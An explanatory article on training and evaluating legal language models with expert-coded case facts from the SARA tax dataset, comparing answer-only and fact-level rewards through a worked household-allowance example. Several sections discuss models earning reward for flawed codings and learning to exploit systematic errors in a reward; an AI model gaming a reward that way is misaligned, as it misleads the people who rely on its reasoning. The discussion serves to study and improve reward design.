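# Expert-coded case facts as direct supervision for legal AI

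## From a case story to coded facts

Expert-coded case facts are structured records that legal experts make of a case so that a computer program can apply a statute to it. Each record lists the people involved, what happened to them, the dates, the sums of money, and the yes/no conditions that determine how the law applies. Researchers in legal AI use these records to train and test language models on converting a story in ordinary English into such a record. The research is narrow, since most of it rests on a small family of datasets about US federal tax, a field whose many explicit rules and figures suit the method unusually well.

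### What the program takes in

A statute encoding is a computer program that applies the rules of a statute to given facts and computes a legal result. Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) point out in *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction* that many governments already compute taxes with expert systems of this sort, and that a dedicated team maintains each one. US companies build similar logic into the tax software they sell to consumers.

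Most of the research uses the encoding from a dataset called SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. For this dataset, presented in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) simplified nine sections of the US tax code and rewrote them in Prolog, a programming language in which the user states rules and facts and then asks a question. Each subsection became one rule that is true if the subsection applies and false otherwise.

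A program like this accepts only coded facts, which are entries of fixed types, so it cannot read a story. The schema lists the permitted types and their arguments. SARA's schema has 61 types. Roughly, a concept was a candidate if the statutes leave it undefined and English expresses it in a single word, such as marrying, residing or paying. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes PROLEG, a logic-programming framework for legal reasoning that also separates rules from facts. The benefits eligibility program in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) also uses coded facts, but takes them as a household record. If an entry is missing, a language model asks the user for it.

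Experts encode a statute once and then keep it up to date, but every taxpayer brings a new story that someone has to turn into coded facts. Holzenberger and Van Durme stress how much repetitive labor this takes, which is why people want a language model to do it. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pipeline, in which the model turns the story into Prolog facts and a Prolog engine runs those facts against rules that humans wrote. They call translation into formal logic a central bottleneck. The results on SARA support this. When its creators coded the stories by hand, their Prolog system answered every question correctly, so with the same rules, a wrong answer must come from the coding of the story or the question.

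A model can also answer directly, without coding the facts first. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested both approaches on SARA. GPT-4o gave the exact tax due in about 10% of cases when it answered directly, and in 82% when it only coded the facts and Prolog calculated the tax. The newer GPT-5.1 scored 82% answering directly and 83% with Prolog. On yes/no questions, answering directly was more accurate for every model they tested, although they suspect that some of those scores reflect memorization of a public dataset. Accuracy alone therefore does not settle the matter in favor of coded facts, but coding also lets a reviewer check the entries to see which facts produced the result.

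### One sentence about Alice

One of the SARA cases opens with the sentence "In 2017, Alice's gross income was $326332." In the version of the dataset that Holzenberger and Van Durme released, four Prolog facts correspond to it:

```
income_(span("income", 23, 28))
start_(span("income", 23, 28), span(20170101, 3, 6))
agent_(span("income", 23, 28), span("Alice", 9, 13))
amount_(span("income", 23, 28), span(326332, 35, 40))
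```

The top line records that an "income" event took place. The numbers 23 and 28 are the character positions where the word "income" starts and ends in the story, so anyone can check where the entry came from. The other three lines give the event's date, its agent (the person whose income it is), and its amount in dollars. Linguists call this style neo-Davidsonian semantics, after the philosopher Donald Davidson. It is mainly convenient because an event can have as many or as few details as the story contains. A marriage, for instance, gets two agent lines, one for each spouse.

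The question needs coding too. "How much tax does Alice have to pay in 2017?" becomes `tax(alice,2017,Amount)`, where `Amount` is the unknown that Prolog solves for.

The sentence gives only a year, but the coded fact has the date 1 January 2017, because the annotation rules call for the first day of the year when the text gives no day. An earlier version of the dataset used 31 December for the same income. The choice should not matter for a tax on whole calendar years, but a model that picked a different day from the experts would fail an exact comparison with their record. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, make the general point that SARA's coding uses only one of several viable ways to formalize certain facts.

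### Copying and characterization

Apart from that convention about dates, coding the Alice sentence only requires copying the name, year and sum from the text, which a careful clerk with no legal training could do. Once a model has found the right words, simple rules can usually convert them into a date or dollar amount. But the copying has to be complete. Holzenberger and Van Durme found that a model that finds an income but omits its amount does practically as badly as one that misses the income.

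Characterization is harder because it requires deciding which legal category the events of a story fall under, and the text may not contain the answer. An invented case shows the difference.

Suppose a statute grants an allowance of 100 if monthly income is below 1,500 for a household of one or two people, or below 2,000 for a household of three or more. Ana earns 1,400 a month. She lives with her daughter, and a cousin sleeps at the flat on weekdays. The figure of 1,400 only needs copying. The size of the household does not stand anywhere in the story, and whoever codes it must decide whether the cousin belongs. The experts in this example leave the cousin out, on the view that a bed on weekdays does not make someone a member of the household. Their coded facts might look like this:

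```
monthly_income(ana, 1400).
household_member(ana).
household_member(daughter).
```

Real benefit rules involve the same kind of question. For US food assistance, the general definition in eCFR's *Part 273—Certification of Eligible Households* (the online edition of the federal regulations) treats people as one household if they live together and customarily buy food and prepare meals together. Someone who lives with others but customarily buys and cooks separately is a household of one. Guidance from the State of Connecticut explains "living together" as sharing a home where people usually sleep, including rooms such as the kitchen or living room; a shared hallway or laundry room is not enough. Ana's cousin, who is there five nights out of seven, might well be "living with" her under that guidance, but the federal definition also depends on whether they buy food and prepare meals together,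 which the story doesn't mention. The cousin could count as a member of the household for one program but not for another.

Lawyers call this kind of vagueness open texture, meaning that competent people can disagree on whether a legal term covers a case. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain it using legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinction between a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. Ana's daughter is in the core of "household", and her cousin is in the penumbra.

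Some systems explicitly separate copying facts from characterizing them. LexGuard, the system in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), first extracts facts about a suspect and then matches each one to an element that the law requires, such as conduct, mental state or harm. Other systems leave the difficult part, characterization, to the user. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that the 1986 encoding of the British Nationality Act could set aside vague concepts such as "good character" and have the user confirm them. This keeps the program simpler, but the facts still have to be characterized. If a program asks Ana how many people are in her household, she has to decide who legally counts as a member, probably without having read the definition.

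SARA requires less legal characterization than one might expect from a legal dataset. The case about Alice's income also states that she and Bob have had "the same principal place of abode since 2015". "Principal place of abode" is the tax code's own phrase, so the story's writer had already characterized the facts. Some SARA cases even state a legal result outright, such as the amount of Alice's taxable income. High scores on such stories are good evidence that a model can copy stated facts, but weaker evidence that it can characterize facts described in everyday language.

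### A correct run on wrong facts

Under the experts' coding, Ana's household has two members and the income limit is 1,500. Her income of 1,400 is below it, so the program awards 100. If the cousin is coded as a member too, the household has three members and the limit is 2,000, and the program again awards 100. Both runs compute correctly and reach the right amount, but the second counts a household member whom the experts do not count. A right final answer computed from wrong coded facts is a spurious success. The error does not harm Ana, but it would give a parent in the same living arrangement with an income of 1,700 an allowance that is not due.

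Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this limit, even though they argue for formal checking in law. Their example is a constitutional test that depends partly on whether an activity is "economic in nature". A formal checker can guarantee that the analysis addresses this question at the proper stage and that the later steps are consistent with the answer, but not that the answer is correct.

Missing facts are also a problem because Prolog uses the closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the record as false. Ana's coded facts don't mention the cousin, and the program treats a deliberate exclusion and an oversight the same way. According to COHUBICOL's summary, the makers of the British Nationality Act program thought the assumption acceptable because legislation often specifies every case in which a condition is meant to hold. The assumption suits stories less well because they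 leave out most of what is true about the people in them.

This happened in SARA, in a story about whether Bob was Alice's dependent. The expected answer was "no", and the program returned it. When Holzenberger and Van Durme reviewed the data, they found that Bob did meet the criteria for a qualifying child, but the closed-world assumption had made Alice trigger an exception, which produced the "no". They edited the story to remove the ambiguity. The program had not malfunctioned, and checking its output against the answer key would not have revealed the problem.

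The researchers also ran the program without any facts extracted from the stories, and it still got 71% of the yes/no test questions right. The program can prove little without facts, so it tends to get questions right when the answer is "no". The researchers had also automatically added statements of legal results, which helped with a few stories. On tax amounts, the program scored 25% without the extracted facts, by a measure that allows some error. A respectable score on yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the stories.

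### What a gold mapping is for

A gold mapping is a case story paired with the coded facts that experts have recorded as correct for it. "Gold" is the usual word in language research for a reference answer, but a gold answer can still be open to dispute. The entry for Alice's income is close to a plain fact, apart from the date, while the entry for Ana's cousin is a professional judgment that another competent lawyer might not share. An ordinary answer key would give only the final 100, but the gold mapping also records the two-person household from which the 100 follows. Researchers can use gold mappings in three ways.

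The easiest way to use gold mappings is to put them in a model's prompt as examples, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Jurayj and colleagues did this with SARA's 100 tax-calculation cases. For each case, a small reasoning model ranked the other 99 by how similar their logical structure was, and the five closest went into the prompt with their gold Prolog. The model then coded the new story following these examples. The researchers informally compare the examples to persuasive precedents, because they show how a statute's terms have been applied before but aren't binding. For Ana, a helpful example would be an earlier story about a lodger or a weekend visitor, with the experts' decision on whether that person counted.

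Supervised fine-tuning uses the gold facts as targets. The model reads a story and predicts entries, and training adjusts its parameters to make the experts' entries more probable. Holzenberger and Van Durme trained models this way on 206 SARA cases. The models learned to find the words that mark an event, then to find the words that give its date, agent or amount and label how each is linked to the event. A predicted fact counted as correct only if it matched the gold fact exactly.

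In reinforcement learning, the model writes several codings of the same story, a rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring codings more likely. Both codings of Ana's household get full marks under an answer-only reward, which checks only the final legal result. A fact-level reward compares the model's entries with the gold mapping, so it gives the coding with the extra cousin a lower score.

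A similar reward exists for legal citations. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) trains Thai legal models with a score that compares the sections of law a model cites with a gold list. The score falls when the model omits a section or wrongly adds one. A list of citations is much simpler than a set of coded facts, so the parallel is limited.

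Heydari and Leowald would take the reward from a formal checker instead. They would use experts' formalizations mainly as a warm start, since a model trained on a small expert corpus learns to reproduce the examples it has seen but does not reliably handle unfamiliar rules. Their proposal has not yet been tested on a benchmark. It also focuses on translating the law itself, and such a checker cannot determine whether a cousin who sleeps over on weekdays is part of the household. A gold mapping contains that answer, but only for stories an expert has already coded.

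## The argument for rewarding the coded facts

An answer-only reward can correct a coding error only in stories where the error changes the result. In Ana's case, counting the cousin raises the income limit from 1,500 to 2,000, so the coding changes the result only if her income falls between those limits. The wrong coding would earn no reward at an income of 1,700, but it earns the full reward at her actual income of 1,400.

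How well a model learns who belongs to a household would therefore depend on how many training stories involve claimants with incomes between 1,500 and 2,000, the range in which household size decides the claim. If hardly any do, a model could count every weekday guest as a member and still receive nearly the maximum reward. The mistake would show up later, when the model handles claims from people in that range.

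Whether this is a fault in the reward depends on what the designer wants to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect automatic rewards, defines a false positive as a reward given for a response that the designer did not intend to reward. Rewarding the coding with the cousin is fine if the designer only wants right answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, because the coding reaches the right answer by flawed steps. Valid reasoning seems the sensible aim for coded facts, because a benefits office would want to run the same record again when Ana's income changes. The synthesis adds that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error in its reward but not a random one, and counting guests as household members is a clearly systematic error.

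### Scoring the facts

A fact-level reward needs a way to compare two lists of facts. The usual measures are precision, recall and F1, which combines them:

```
precision = correct predicted facts / all predicted facts
recall    = correct predicted facts / all gold facts
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The gold mapping for Ana has three facts: two household members and one income. A model that adds the cousin predicts four facts, of which three are correct. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 1 because it found all three gold facts, and its F1 is about 0.86.

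A designer can combine this score with the final answer:

```
reward = w × F1 + (1 − w) × A
```

Here `A` is 1 if the program's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and `w` is a weight between 0 and 1. With `w` at 0.5 and Ana's income at 1,400, five possible codings score as follows.

| Coding of Ana's story | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answer | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the experts' | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | right | 1.00 |
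| Cousin added | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | right | 0.93 |
| Daughter left out | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | right | 0.90 |
| Income left out | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.40 |
| Daughter entered as "child" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | right | 0.83 |

The answer term gives the same credit to the experts' coding and to the coding that includes the cousin, but F1 scores them differently. F1 gives 0.80 both for leaving out the daughter and for leaving out the income, because it treats all facts as equally important, although Ana loses her allowance only when the income is missing. In the last row, calling the daughter "child" changes nothing in law but scores worse than adding a person who does not belong, which is awkward for the whole scheme.

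F1 also becomes less sensitive as records get longer. One extra fact lowers F1 to 0.86 when there are three gold facts, but only to 0.98 when there are thirty, which reduces the combined reward by less than 0.01. Some training algorithms partly compensate by rescaling rewards among the codings sampled for one story, but a single coding with a wrong answer in that group would still make so small a difference negligible.

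Similar rewards are already used elsewhere. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logical reasoning with one reward for the final answer and the structure of the response, and further rewards for each path of reasoning. The path rewards depend on the path's verdict, its proof and its consistency with the final decision, so a correct final answer alone does not earn them. This method differs from using gold mappings because the correct verdict for each path follows from the gold answer, so no expert has to record intermediate facts.

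### What a blank record earns

SARA allows a rough estimate of how much reward a model could get for its answers without extracting any facts. A model that had learned to write nothing would get the scores that Holzenberger and Van Durme recorded without extracted facts, which were 71% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the tax amounts. Its F1 on the gold facts would be zero. The best of their trained models reached 89% on the yes/no questions, so an answer-only reward would give the model that writes nothing most of the available reward on those questions.

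Part of the yes/no score comes from negation as failure, the Prolog mechanism behind the closed-world assumption, which turns every failed proof into a "no". Always guessing the more common answer scores 50% on these questions, so they divide evenly between "yes" and "no". The "no" questions can therefore supply at most 50 of the 71 points, and at least 21 must come from "yes" questions. The automatically added statements of legal results probably account for many of those 21. For instance, if a question depends only on Alice's taxable income and the story states that amount, the program can answer without the rest of the story. Negation as failure can also produce a "yes" when a rule applies unless there is an exception and the blank record doesn't establish one.

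The tax questions are harder to get right by accident. In the three that Holzenberger and Van Durme examined closely, the blank record produced a tax of $0, which was wrong each time. The 25% figure is uncertain by about 17 points in either direction because the test set contains few of these questions.

Trained models also had spurious successes. One model coded a hospital as an educational institution and added dates for a period of service that were not in the gold facts, but the program still returned the correct "no". Another model read a payment of $53,200 as 53, so the program calculated a tax of $344,428 instead of $344,848, an error of about 0.1%. A reward that tolerates small deviations, as the accuracy measure for SARA does, could easily give that coding full credit. Comparing the coded facts with the gold facts catches the mistakes in both cases.

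### How wrong programs take hold

Long before anyone raised this problem for tax law, researchers had encountered it in semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into queries or programs that a computer can run. Early parsers learned from sentences paired with expert-written programs. Around 2010, many researchers began to train on the answers alone because they thought the programs were too slow and difficult to collect. They soon found programs that gave the right answer by coincidence.

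Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, give the example of an instruction to move a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. A program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1 produces the same picture. A model rewarded for that program learns that "man in the yellow hat" means whoever wears a red shirt. In their dataset, each example had on average at least 1,600 programs that reached the right result, almost none of which captured the instructions' meaning.

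They also explain why more training may not fix this. A model mostly tries programs to which it already assigns high probability. Wrong programs that reach the right result far outnumber correct ones, so the model usually finds a wrong one first, gets the reward, and becomes more likely to write it again. Suppose the wrong program starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one. Both earn the same reward, but about 99% of the reinforcement goes to the wrong one. Guu and colleagues added randomness to the search and spread the reinforcement more evenly over all programs that reach the right result, which improved accuracy considerably. But an even spread still reinforces the coding with Ana's cousin as much as the experts' coding.

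Modern language models start from a much better position than the parsers of 2017, but the problem remains. *FAPO* (2025) examined models at the start of reinforcement learning in mathematics and found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of their correct answers. Rewarding these answers helped the models improve quickly at first, but later held training back by reinforcing the unreliable reasoning behind them. This suggests increasing the weight on the coded facts during training, though nobody appears to have tried this with legal facts.

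The best-known comparison of the two kinds of supervision also comes from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained on grade-school word problems, either on final answers only or on the individual steps as well. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind correct answers. The best model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone had a faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on steps. The raters often disagreed, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Depending on how one counts their disagreements, the first figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%.

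### The case for answers alone

The same experiment also provides the best evidence for training on answers alone. Models trained this way gave about as many wrong final answers (23.5%) as models trained to imitate human solutions (22.3%), and they needed less labeling. An agency that only cares about paying the right amount might reasonably choose this approach.

Uesato and colleagues also found that a model can learn something about steps from answers. They trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its judgments agreed better with human labels of the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. Reinforcement learning against this reward model cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5% without any human labels for steps. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset, and there is reason to expect a weaker effect in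 law. A wrong step in a word problem usually spoils the final number, so the answers contain plenty of information about the steps. In law, a reward model would need stories in which counting weekday guests changed the result to learn that those guests don't count.

Formal records can also be quicker to collect than answers, contrary to what most people assume. In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) gave one expert 50 questions about a large public database. The expert took 82 seconds per question to find the answers by hand and 21 seconds to build a query with a purpose-made interface, and the two methods were about equally accurate. Training on the queries instead of the answers also raised the F1 of the system's answers from 66.8 to 71.7. One person and 50 mostly simple questions are thin evidence, and some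 questions had long lists of answers that took time to copy out, whereas a tax bill is a single number. An office that has already decided thousands of claims would also have the results on file, so for law, answers are probably still quicker to collect wherever such files exist. Where they don't, someone has to work out each result anyway, and an expert who codes the facts can leave the calculation to the program.

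Yih and colleagues expect the extra labels to help little in domains where there are few ways to get from a question to its answer. Yes/no legal questions are the opposite case, because very many different records lead to the same "no".

#### Equally valid codings

Some critics would say there is no single correct record to compare with. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) found that the correct program for a question about a Wikipedia table had, on average, about 3,000 equivalents that gave the same answers on every altered table they tried. A legal schema with 61 fixed types leaves some of this freedom, but much less than their query language does.

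A model produced a harmless variant on one SARA story by marking two mentions of "Alice" as the person who received an income. The Prolog program compares people only by name, so the second mention has no effect on the result. Exact matching still counts it as an error because its character positions are not in the gold facts.

Such penalties can harm training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how rigid matching rules in mathematics reject many valid answers, so the model gets no credit for correct work. It investigates keeping the fast rule as the main check and using a small language model to review rejected answers. Coded facts also allow simpler fixes. Comparing names and amounts without their positions in the text would remove the penalty for the second Alice, and a list of accepted synonyms would remove the penalty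 for entering the daughter as "child". The objection to exact matching is sound, but it is a much weaker objection to gold facts themselves.

#### Testing a coding under changed amounts

A more ambitious alternative uses no gold facts. The tester varies the amounts in the record or the statute's thresholds, keeps the rest of the record fixed, and runs the program again to look for wrong results. For example, if the error about the cousin shows up at an income of 1,700, changing the income to that amount would expose it.

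Pasupat and Liang did this with tables. In one example, the question is where the last first-place finish in a list of races took place, and the answer is Thailand. A program that picks the race with the longest time also returns Thailand, but only because of the figures in that table. They generated 30 altered tables per question, selected the five that best separated the candidate programs, and had people answer the question again for each. In the examples where a correct program survived, this eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs. However, errors and ambiguities in the new answers eliminated the correct programs in 9% of the examples. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset that already allowed a similar check, since it pairs each sentence with four different images and a spurious program will probably fail on at least one of them.

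However, people had to supply the answers for the altered tables. Running both codings of Ana's story at 1,700 shows that they give different results, but not which one is right. To say whether Ana should get the allowance at 1,700, an expert has to decide whether the cousin is a member of the household. The test is still of some use, because it lets the expert make that legal judgment without learning a schema.

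Later work in semantic parsing looked for ways around the human answers, and for Ana's story none of them is reassuring:

- Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, run all candidate programs and discard those whose results differ strongly from the majority's. If most candidates count the cousin, the vote confirms the error.
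- Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, favor programs that treat the same phrase alike in related examples. Together with a more consistent programming language, this improved on the best earlier result by 10 percentage points. A model that always counts guests is perfectly consistent.
- *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (2018) checks whether the original sentence can be reconstructed from the program. The cousin does appear in Ana's story, so a record that includes the cousin might well reconstruct it better than the experts' record does.

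Changing amounts also fails to expose some errors. If a model leaves out Ana's daughter, the household shrinks from two members to one, but the limit is 1,500 either way, so no income reveals the omission. The tester would also have to add another person to the household, which brings the experts' version to three members and the faulty one to two. With a real statute, the number of combinations grows quickly, and any set of tests will have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in computer programming. Of the programs that an incomplete set of tests rewarded, 8.82% failed a stricter set. An audit confirmed that close to half of those were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as defects in the stricter tests.

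Changed amounts work much better in combination with a gold mapping. Once experts have coded Ana's household, the program can compute the right result at any income, and a reward can measure how often the model's coding gives the same result. Over the fifteen incomes from 1,000 to 2,400 in steps of 100, the coding with the cousin matches at all but the five from 1,500 to 1,900, for a score of 0.67. The coding that calls the daughter "child" matches at all fifteen, provided the program only counts members. A lawyer would also rank the "child" coding higher, but exact F1 ranks it lower. The experts still have to code the story, but the model doesn't have to match their exact wording.

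### A formal checker as the main source of reward

Heydari and Leowald propose to get most of the training signal from software. Their model translates a legal text into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. A small program, the kernel, then checks for type errors, such as an operation applied to the wrong kind of object, and tests whether the translation can ever violate a stated constraint, for example that tax owed is never negative. A translation with any type errors gets zero. If it has none, it gets partial credit if it fails the constraints and full marks if it passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples.

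After the warm start on experts' formalizations, the model samples several translations of each text, and the kernel's scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. When the results for a text are mixed or uncertain, experts correct them, and the corrections are added to both the corpus and the tests. This approach is attractive because the kernel scores several stages of the work separately. Researchers in mathematics have needed human labels for every step to get that level of detail.

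The proposal concerns encoding statutes, so one translation serves every later case, and textbooks may already contain worked examples to test it on. Heydari and Leowald have no benchmark results of their own and rely mainly on the success of similar methods in mathematics and some early results on legal text. They say the reward is impossible to game "in the relevant sense" because it is never given for anything the kernel cannot certify. The kernel certifies form, internal consistency and test results, but not premises.

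If the method were applied to the facts of a case, its checks would not show whether Ana's cousin belongs to the household. An entry that lists the cousin as a household member has the right type, violates no obvious constraint, and leads to the expected 100. If the model sampled eight codings, some with the cousin and some without, all eight would pass. During training, the proposed procedure discards any group in which every candidate passes, because the model can learn nothing from it, and sends experts only the mixed or uncertain groups, so Ana's story would probably never reach an expert.

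## How the tax and benefits datasets were built

A fact-level reward needs records written by hand. SARA is a good example of how this is done because its makers coded the same tax stories three times, in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and explained much of what they changed.

### Stories written to fit the statute

Holzenberger and colleagues started from the law and wrote the stories to fit it. They picked nine sections of the tax code that have plenty of Treasury regulations explaining them. The sections cover the tax on individuals, marriage, dependents, exemptions and deductions, and employment. They cut very specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure the remaining text refers only to the nine sections. They also assumed that every tax year is a calendar year. The simplified text keeps the structure of US tax law but would be no use for preparing a real tax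 return.

The researchers wrote two short stories for each subsection, one in which the rule applies and one in which it doesn't, for a total of 276 stories with yes/no questions. They made another 100 stories, with questions about how much tax someone owes, by randomly combining pairs of the existing stories and fixing the contradictions by hand. The stories average 46 words, or about four sentences.

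A law professor vetted the stories for coherence and plausibility. The researchers also translated every story into Prolog facts by hand, so that a single query would return the expected answer. They mention no separate legal review of those facts. The main check on the coding was therefore whether the query returned the right answer, and incorrect facts that happen to produce it can pass just as easily whether an expert or a model wrote them.

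Writing the stories from the statute also kept hard cases out, because the writer needed to know each answer in advance. If SARA covered Ana's allowance, for example, a writer would take the rule for households of three or more and invent one family that plainly has three members and another that plainly has two. The writer would leave out a cousin who sleeps at the flat on weekdays, because it would be unclear whether the cousin counts as a member. In a benefits office, the facts come before anyone applies the rule, and nobody has chosen them for their clarity.

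The stories often borrow the statute's language, partly because their writers started from it. In one, Alice and Bob "were legally separated under a decree of divorce", which is almost word for word the tax code's phrase.

The researchers put some everyday knowledge into the program so that nobody would have to code it for each story. For example, under the program's rules, a marriage ends when either spouse dies, and an event with no recorded end is still going on.

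### Recording the steps in between

The second version of SARA added a layer of annotations between the story and the final answer. In *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) divided the work of applying a statute into four subtasks and annotated SARA for each, entirely by hand and with regular guidance from a legal scholar.

Three of the subtasks concern only the text of the law. Annotators first mark the placeholders in a rule, phrases such as "a taxpayer" or "the taxable year" that stand for something different in each case. They then note which placeholders in a subsection refer to the same thing. Finally, they record how the rules connect, which takes expertise because many of the connections are implicit. In the section on dependents, for instance, the person one subsection calls the taxpayer is the same person another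 calls the dependent.

In the remaining subtask, the annotator takes a subsection and a case, fills in the subsection's placeholders with values from the case, and records whether the subsection applies. Some of these values take legal work to find. For example, deciding whether Alice is a "surviving spouse" requires identifying her deceased spouse and the dependent who lives with her. The annotations supply both where they are relevant.

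For Ana, a record in this style might look like this:

```
household_size = 2
income_limit   = 1500
rule_applies   = true
```

Adding the cousin would change the first two values to 3 and 2,000, although Ana would still get 100. Entering the daughter as "child" would change nothing. A reward based on these values would therefore penalize the legal mistake but not the harmless difference in wording, while exact matching of facts does not distinguish between the two. The reward would still miss a coding that replaced the daughter with the cousin, because the count would still be two.

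Holzenberger and Van Durme used two grades of data. People made the "gold" annotations. For the "silver" annotations, they used the Prolog program to fill in the values for every combination of subsection and story outside the test set. This multiplied the training data by 210. It's an easy way to get more examples, but the program works from the hand-coded facts, so one mistake in coding a story can recur under every subsection that depends on the miscoded fact.

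### Tying facts to words

The third version had a more practical purpose. In 2023, Holzenberger and Van Durme wanted to train models to extract the facts from the stories, and the existing records were badly suited to that. The entries had no clear link to the text, and the annotators had used the schema somewhat inconsistently. The change is easiest to see in how each version records a marriage:

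```
2020:  marriage_(alice_and_bob).
2021:  marriage_("married").
2023:  marriage_(span("married", 67, 73)).
```

In 2020 the researchers made up a name for the event. The second version used words from the story instead, and the third added the position of those words. The list of permitted fact types stayed at roughly 60, so the changes mostly affected how to fill them in.

Under the new rules, annotators were to mark a single word for each event where possible. "Gross income" became "income", and "Alice was born" became "born". Bob's birth is also labeled "born", so the program tells the two events apart by their positions in the text. Alice's is at characters 165 to 168, and Bob's is at 198 to 201. The program still identifies people by name alone, which works as long as no two people in a story share a name.

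Some phrases were hard to divide. "Principal place of abode", for example, describes both the fact that Alice and Bob live somewhere and the place where they live. The older record used almost the same words for both, while the new one marks "abode" as the event and "place" as the location. No reader would naturally split the phrase this way, but it gives each entry its own piece of text.

The annotators followed two more rules for dates. First, they removed the end date from events that the statutes treat as instantaneous, namely births, deaths, deductions, incomes, joint returns and payments. Earlier records had given Alice's birth the same start and end date, which added an entry for a model to find without adding any information. Second, when they knew only the year, they put start dates on 1 January, as with Alice's income, and end dates on 31 December.

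The researchers also had to change the program. They rewrote dates as plain numbers, so that 3 February 2017 became 20170203, and added functions to extract the year, month and day. A dataset of coded facts depends on the statute encoding that uses it, so anyone who improves one should expect to have to fix the other.

### Facts with nowhere to point

Requiring every fact to point to words in the story had a price. Before training, Holzenberger and Van Durme removed all entries that their extraction method could not have produced. They lost more than they kept:

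| Part of SARA | Stories | Entries kept | Entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 206 | 2,830 | 3,099 |
| Development (for tuning) | 50 | 664 | 411 |
| Test | 120 | 1,305 | 1,719 |

Entries failed for two reasons. The method could not handle two overlapping marked passages, so it kept only the one that started earlier. It also could not produce a value that the text doesn't contain. For example, "Bob earned $300000 every year from 2015 to 2019" describes five incomes, but the years 2016, 2017 and 2018 are not in the sentence. The person who coded the story wrote a small Prolog rule that generates an income for each year, so this one sentence yields twenty entries, four per income.

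Repetition of this kind probably explains why the losses are so uneven. About 21 training stories, a tenth of the total, account for 96% of the rejected entries in that set, an average of more than 140 per story. Most of the other stories lost little or nothing.

With the reduced records, the program still answered 97% of the yes/no test questions correctly and got 90% of the test tax amounts right within SARA's tolerance. This suggests that many of the lost entries were irrelevant to the question. For example, Bob's income in 2016 doesn't matter to a question about 2017.

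In one test story, the filter discarded a payment that affected the tax, so the reduced record gave $15,213 instead of the correct $14,470. SARA's measure counts an amount as correct if it is off by less than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger, so the $743 error was within the allowed margin. Four of the five trained models still found the payment. Scoring them against the reduced record would lower their precision for including a fact that the story supports, and a reward based on that record would train a model to omit it.

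A more flexible schema would lose fewer facts. SARA can express time only through start and end dates, while people use phrases like "every year", "still" and "at the time". Holzenberger and Van Durme suggest that event calculus, a logic for reasoning about what is true at a given time, could stay closer to the language of the stories. They did not adopt it, because they would have had to rewrite the program that encodes the statutes.

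### What the re-annotation uncovered

The researchers reviewed the stories again in 2023 and edited four of them. The most serious case was the story about whether Bob was Alice's dependent, where the program's wrong "no" had matched the answer key. Even after the correction, a blank record gets this question right, so it is a poor test of whether a model has read the story.

Two other stories form a pair that tests another rule on dependents. The researchers found both somewhat ambiguous and added a sentence to clarify them.

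The fourth edit dealt with dates that fell on Sundays. Some countries start the week on Sunday and others end it then, and the outcome of an unemployment tax case can depend on which week a day falls in. One story mentioned 19 March, 2 April and 3 December 2017, all of which were Sundays, so the researchers moved each date back by a day. The ambiguity came from an unstated assumption about calendars rather than from vague legal concepts, and a lawyer would be unlikely to object to the original story on first reading.

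Four edits in 376 stories is a low number, but it isn't an error rate, because the researchers were redesigning the records and reported the problems they came across. A different team looking for mistakes might have found more. The stories are also very short, and their authors wrote them to be clear, so a collection of real claims would presumably contain more errors.

### What a coding guideline has to settle

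The published rules for SARA are mostly about form, such as which word to mark and which date to enter. Its makers had less need for rules on contested categories because they could rewrite an ambiguous story, which a benefits office can't do with Ana's. Legal scholars who code large numbers of court opinions have the same problem. They usually prepare a codebook, a manual that defines each category and gives examples, and test it on a sample before coding the rest. A codebook for Ana's allowance would have to answer several questions that SARA's makers either settled in passing or never faced.

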